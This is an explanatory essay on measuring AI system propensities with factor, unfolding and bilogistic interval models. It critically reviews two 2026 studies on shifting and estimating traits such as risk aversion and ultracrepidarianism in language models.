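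A disposition should also predict behaviour on items left out of the analysis. If eight items all have loadings of .7, the total of the first seven should correlate at about .65 with the eighth. If half of the variance the seven items share comes from a habit of agreeing, and the new item loads at .7 on the disposition but isn't affected by the habit, the correlation would be about .46. A sample of 25 systems is too small to distinguish these cases, because the 95 per cent interval around .65 runs from about .34 to .83.

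Interventions are the most direct test of the causal claim that Borsboom and his coauthors make. If a developer lowers the disposition by one standard deviation, each item should fall by its loading, so items with loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5 should fall by .8, .7, .6 and .5 standard deviations. Ratings of reversed statements should rise, but if the developer has only weakened a habit of agreeing, they would fall along with the rest.

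Changing a single item can also help distinguish a shared disposition from a network. Suppose the developer could stop a system from giving way on disputed sums, lowering that item by one standard deviation without directly changing any other. If one disposition lies behind the battery, the other seven items should stay where they were. In the network described earlier, each would eventually fall by about .49 standard deviations.

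Real interventions rarely change only the disposition. Fine-tuning a model on disputed sums might change its arithmetic and tone as well as its general disposition to defer. The developer therefore needs control items that deference shouldn't affect, such as the same sums without an objection. The predicted changes also assume that loadings estimated from differences between systems apply to changes within one system, which Molenaar's argument about individuals and populations gives reason to doubt. If the eight items changed in proportion to their loadings and the controls did not change, the developer would have evidence for the disposition that no fit index can provide.

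## 2026: propensity models with a lower and an upper limit

A factor model can fit well when no disposition explains the answers, but it can also be rejected when a single disposition produces every answer in a battery. This can happen because the model assumes that a higher position on the factor always changes an item's score in the same direction, which is false for many tendencies. Suppose an AI system has to choose between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A system that avoids all risk takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, so success requires a moderate attitude to risk.

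*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses this choice to introduce a model in which every item has a lower and an upper limit. In the paper, a *propensity* is a systematic tendency in behaviour, and a system is likely to pass an item if its propensity lies between the item's limits. On the paper's scale of risk aversion, which runs from −3 (extremely risk-seeking) to 3 (extremely risk-averse), the limits for this choice are −3 and 1.

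### Three negative correlations from one trait

If the limits are sharp, a system passes an item only when its propensity lies between them. In an example with three items, the limits are −3 to −1, −1 to 1 and 1 to 3, and the systems' propensities are spread evenly from −3 to 3. Each system then passes exactly one item. A third of the systems pass each item, so its variance is 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9. No system passes two items, so the covariance of each pair is 0 − 1/3 × 1/3, or −1/9, and every correlation is −.5.

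Under the one-factor model, the product of the three correlations is

λ₁λ₂ × λ₁λ₃ × λ₂λ₃ = (λ₁λ₂λ₃)²

A square can't be negative, but the product here is −.125, so no single factor could produce these correlations, even though one trait explains every answer. Reversing the scoring of an item fixed the over-refusal benchmark, but it doesn't help here because it changes the sign of two correlations, which leaves the product negative.

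A principal component analysis of the three items gives two components, each explaining half the variance. One contrasts the first item with the third, and the other contrasts the middle item with the outer two. A system's position on the single scale determines both components, but an analyst might well name them "direction" and "moderation" and report two unrelated dispositions.

Psychologists have long known about this extra factor. Coombs and Kao (1960), in *On a Connection Between Factor Analysis and Multidimensional Unfolding*, simulated people who rank options by how close each is to their own ideal. When the ideals varied in r dimensions, factor analysis of the correlations between people's rankings gave r + 1 factors. Van Schuur and Kiers (1994), in *Why Factor-Analysis Often Is the Incorrect Model for Analyzing Bipolar Concepts*, complained that many researchers still didn't recognise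 the problem and often interpreted the two factors from one scale as two unrelated dimensions.

Models for such items, called *unfolding models*, descend from the attitude scales that Louis Thurstone built in the 1920s. Polak (2011), in *Item analysis of single-peaked response data*, illustrates them with drinks that range from sweet to sour. The number of drinks a person likes doesn't show whether the person prefers sweet or sour, but the average position of those drinks does. Likewise, the total score on the three items above doesn't distinguish between the systems, since every system scores 1. Thurstone's scales took a lot of work to build and fell out of use after Rensis Likert published a simpler way of scoring attitudes in 1932.

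In Contreras's questionnaire, some models rejected two nearly opposite statements about following instructions. A moderate position between the two could explain this, and would be an example of a propensity with a lower and an upper limit, but a habit of disagreeing could also explain it.

Factor analysis fails differently if every item has the same limits. If all the items require a propensity between −1 and 1, systems inside that band pass every item and systems outside it fail every item, so one factor fits perfectly. But the factor measures only whether a system is inside the band, so reckless and timid systems get the same score. Petrova and Burden's general alignment factor could partly reflect this effect, because their judge could mark down both extremes.

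### The bilogistic formula

Real limits aren't sharp, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two logistic curves. For a system with propensity θ and an item with lower limit l and upper limit u,

P(pass) = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The first curve rises as θ passes the lower limit, and the second falls as θ passes the upper one. If the upper limit is infinitely high, the second curve always equals 1 and the formula reduces to the two-parameter logistic model.

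The quantities a′ and A correct a fault in the plain product. With a slope of 1 and limits of −1 and 1, even a system exactly in the middle would pass only 53 per cent of the time. A narrow interval should mean that few systems are suitable, not that a perfectly suitable system often fails. If r is half the width of the interval and a is the basic slope, the corrections are

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)²

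The first makes the curves steeper for narrow intervals, and the second raises the peak to exactly 1. The chance of passing at either limit stays close to a half (between 50 and 57 per cent when a = 1). In the choice between gambles when a = 1, a system at −1 always passes. The chance falls to 90 per cent at 0, 54 per cent at 1, 17 per cent at 2 and 4 per cent at 3.

### Estimating one system's propensity

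Another language model supplies the limits in advance, so θ is the only unknown. The evaluator chooses the θ that makes the system's passes and failures most probable, which means maximising

ℓ(θ) = Σ[yᵢ ln pᵢ(θ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ(θ))]

where yᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose a battery has 20 items for each of the three intervals in the earlier example, and a system passes none of the items with limits −3 to −1, 18 of those with limits −1 to 1, and 5 of those with limits 1 to 3. With a = 1, the best estimate is about .5.

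This method works with a single system because the annotated limits provide the information about the items that factor analysis has to get from correlations across many respondents.

The formula has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't allow for careless errors. The chance of passing at the midpoint is exactly 1, so a single failure there rules out that value of θ. If an unbiased system passes 49 of 50 items with limits −1 to 1, the best estimates of θ are about .2 and −.2, which fit equally well.

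The second is that systems at opposite extremes can get the same results. In the battery of 60 items, a system far below −3 and one far above 3 would both fail every item. Recording which wrong option a system chose would often show which extreme it was at, but the method records only pass or fail.

### Shifting twelve models with system prompts

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested ten openly available language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They wrote 1,412 easy multiple-choice items on four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the tendency to give opinions on matters one knows nothing about. GPT-4.1 annotated the lower and upper limits.

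Each model answered without a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's message) and with each of seven system prompts meant to move it to levels from −3 to 3. For strong risk aversion, for example, the instruction was to take the safer option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than twice the average payoff.

The correlation between the level a prompt was meant to produce and the estimated level was at least .90 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. This shows that the estimates respond to large, deliberate changes in behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they detect the small differences between models without such prompts, since the prompts practically dictated how to answer.

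The study takes low correlations as a sign that some models resist being shifted, but GPT-4o's correlation of only .60 for extraversion is due to one estimate. When the prompt demanded extreme introversion, GPT-4o's estimate was 1.44, on the extraverted side, with a standard error of 1.96. Without that estimate, the correlation is .99. The same prompt gave estimates of 2.74 for Nvidia's Nemotron and 3.16 for a version of Qwen 3. A demand for introversion seems very unlikely to have made these models extremely extraverted, and the confusion between the two ends of the scale is a likelier explanation.

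Some of the estimates without prompts are also doubtful. The study describes o1 as leaning introverted, with an estimate of −.94, but the standard error is again 1.96. Llama 3.2 was rated extremely risk-seeking without a prompt (−2.79), yet its estimate was only −.27 when it was prompted to take the maximum risk.

### Predictions with and without propensities

The study then asked whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will answer correctly. The test used 360 reading questions, half of which the accompanying text didn't answer, so that the right response was to say so. Ten models answered under prompts for low, neutral and high ultracrepidarianism. For each model and prompt, a random forest (a prediction method that averages many decision trees) learned to predict success from 18 ratings of the abilities each question requires. The researchers then added the questions'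 annotated propensity limits. The table gives the average AUC on questions the forest hadn't seen:

| Intended level of ultracrepidarianism | Abilities only | Plus limits for ultracrepidarianism | Plus limits for all four propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | .686 | .703 | .689 |
| 0 | .673 | .689 | .693 |
| 2 | .670 | .689 | .689 |

The improvement is real but small, and it doesn't quite establish the abstract's claim that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on other tasks. As the study describes the set-up, the forest received the questions' limits, not the models' estimated propensities. The result therefore shows that the annotations contain useful information about the questions. Testing the abstract's claim would require putting each model's θ from the first battery into the formula and comparing the predicted passes with the observed ones.

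On six existing benchmarks, including law school admission questions, the limits raised the AUC by only .0015 when the forest had been trained on other questions from the same benchmark. They raised it by .019 (p = .007) when the forest had not been trained on any questions from that benchmark. This p-value overstates the evidence because it was calculated as if the twelve models were independent, although they come from only four families.

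Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether the midpoint of each question's interval works as well as its two limits. Questions that demand perfect neutrality and questions that the propensity doesn't affect can both have a midpoint of 0, and only the width of the interval distinguishes them. Replacing the limits with their midpoint lowered the AUC by .009 to .017 on the reading questions and by about .007 to .008 on new benchmarks. Most of these differences were statistically significant.

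### A battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026 an overlapping group, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released materials for 28 propensities in five clusters:

- survival (risk aversion and preference for immediate rewards)
- needs (four, including the need for power)
- the Big Five personality traits
- influence (seven, including cooperativeness, narcissism and ultracrepidarianism)
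- ten values, such as tradition and security

Experts wrote a rubric describing the levels from −3 to 3 for each propensity. GPT-4o then generated 8,376 items, each with a correct option, a biased option and an option that is wrong for some other reason. It stored the intended limits with each item. GPT-5.1 later annotated the limits using the same rubrics, without access to the stored limits.

The two sets of limits matched exactly for 30.5 per cent of the items, and both limits were within one level for 83.2 per cent. These figures are less impressive than they look. There are only six stored intervals, in equal numbers for each propensity:

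- −2 to 3, −1 to 3 and 0 to 3, for items that test bias towards the negative end
- −3 to 2, −3 to 1 and −3 to 0, for items that test bias towards the positive end

An annotator who recognised only the direction of the bias could always choose the middle interval from the appropriate group, and would then match exactly 33 per cent of the time and be within one level every time. The reported agreement therefore shows that GPT-5.1 can usually tell which way an item is biased, but gives little reason to think it can grade how strong a bias the item tolerates.

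Agreement also varied greatly between propensities. GPT-5.1 exactly matched 62.1 per cent of the intervals for cooperativeness but only 6.2 per cent for psychopathy. The wording of the rubrics might explain some of the discrepancies. The cooperativeness rubric gives a lower limit of −2 to tasks that a system fails once its bias reaches −2, but a system with a bias of −2 still passes a task whose stored lower limit is −2.

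Every stored interval reaches one end of the scale, so each item has only one limit that matters. An ordinary two-parameter model could handle such items if the evaluator reverse-scored half of them. The battery as designed therefore can't show whether a model with two limits is necessary. Evaluators who use the bilogistic formula should also treat a limit at the end of the scale as infinite. Otherwise, the formula gives a system at 3 only about a 50 per cent chance on an item that even the most biased system in that direction should pass.

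Romero and colleagues didn't estimate the propensity of any AI system. They acknowledge that the limits have no ground truth, because the same rubrics guided both the writing and the annotation of the items. Nobody has yet shown that the 28 propensities are distinct in AI systems. For example, the battery has separate scales for power as a value and the need for power, but the two might measure the same thing.

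### Testing the fit of an interval model

The only measure of fit in the February study is a pseudo-R², which compares the fitted curve's predictions with those of a simpler baseline. It ranges from −.22 to 1.00 across models and prompts. Under the usual definition, a negative value means the curve predicts worse than the system's overall pass rate. A low value doesn't always mean the curve fits badly, because there is almost no variation to explain when a system passes nearly everything.

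A more informative test would group the items by their limits and compare the observed passes in each group with the number the formula predicts. The table does this for the earlier system with an estimate of .5 (system A) and for another system that passes more items at the low end (system B):

| Limits (20 items each) | A: observed | A: predicted | B: observed | B: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
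| −3 to −1 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.6 |
| −1 to 1 | 18 | 17.8 | 18 | 19.0 |
| 1 to 3 | 5 | 4.6 | 5 | 3.2 |

The predictions for system B use an estimate of .33, although −.33 would fit equally well. If that estimate and the limits were right, B would pass five or more items in the first group only about once in 4,000 attempts. B may be cautious in some situations and reckless in others, in which case no single θ would describe it.

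The October battery would allow a direct test of that explanation, because its items for each propensity cover ten contexts, such as financial advice and cybersecurity. An evaluator could fit one θ to all the contexts, then a separate θ to each, and multiply the gain in log-likelihood by two. If a single propensity is enough, the result should approximately follow a chi-square distribution with 9 degrees of freedom and exceed 16.92 only 5 per cent of the time. The answers all come from one system, so the test becomes more sensitive as the evaluator adds items, just as the ordinary chi-square test does with more respondents. For that reason, the evaluator should also report how far apart the ten estimates are.

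Annotated limits allow these tests to be run on one system, but they make a failed test ambiguous. System B may have no single propensity, or GPT-4.1 may have put the wrong limits on some of the items that B passed.

Other annotation errors would leave the fit unchanged. If every limit is one level too high, the estimated propensity will also be one level too high and the predictions will be the same, so no fit test can detect the error, however many items the evaluator adds. The February instructions probably cause a related error. They define a limit as the last whole level at which a system would still choose correctly more than half the time, while the formula treats it as the point where the chance of a correct choice is about a half. That point usually lies further out, before the next level, so the estimates for biased systems will tend to be too close to zero.

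Evaluators can avoid annotation by estimating the items' positions from the answers, as unfolding models usually do. One such method, MUDFOLD, counts cases where a respondent passes two items but fails one that lies between them. These errors should be rare if the items form a single scale and their intervals are similarly wide. MUDFOLD's coefficient H is 1 minus the ratio of observed errors to the number expected if the items were unrelated, so 5 errors where 25 were expected give an H of .80. *MUDFOLD & Unfolding* (Van Blokland-Vogelesang, 1985) discusses whether unrelated items are a suitable standard of comparison, a question that also applies to the CFI's baseline. Estimating positions this way again requires many unrelated respondents.
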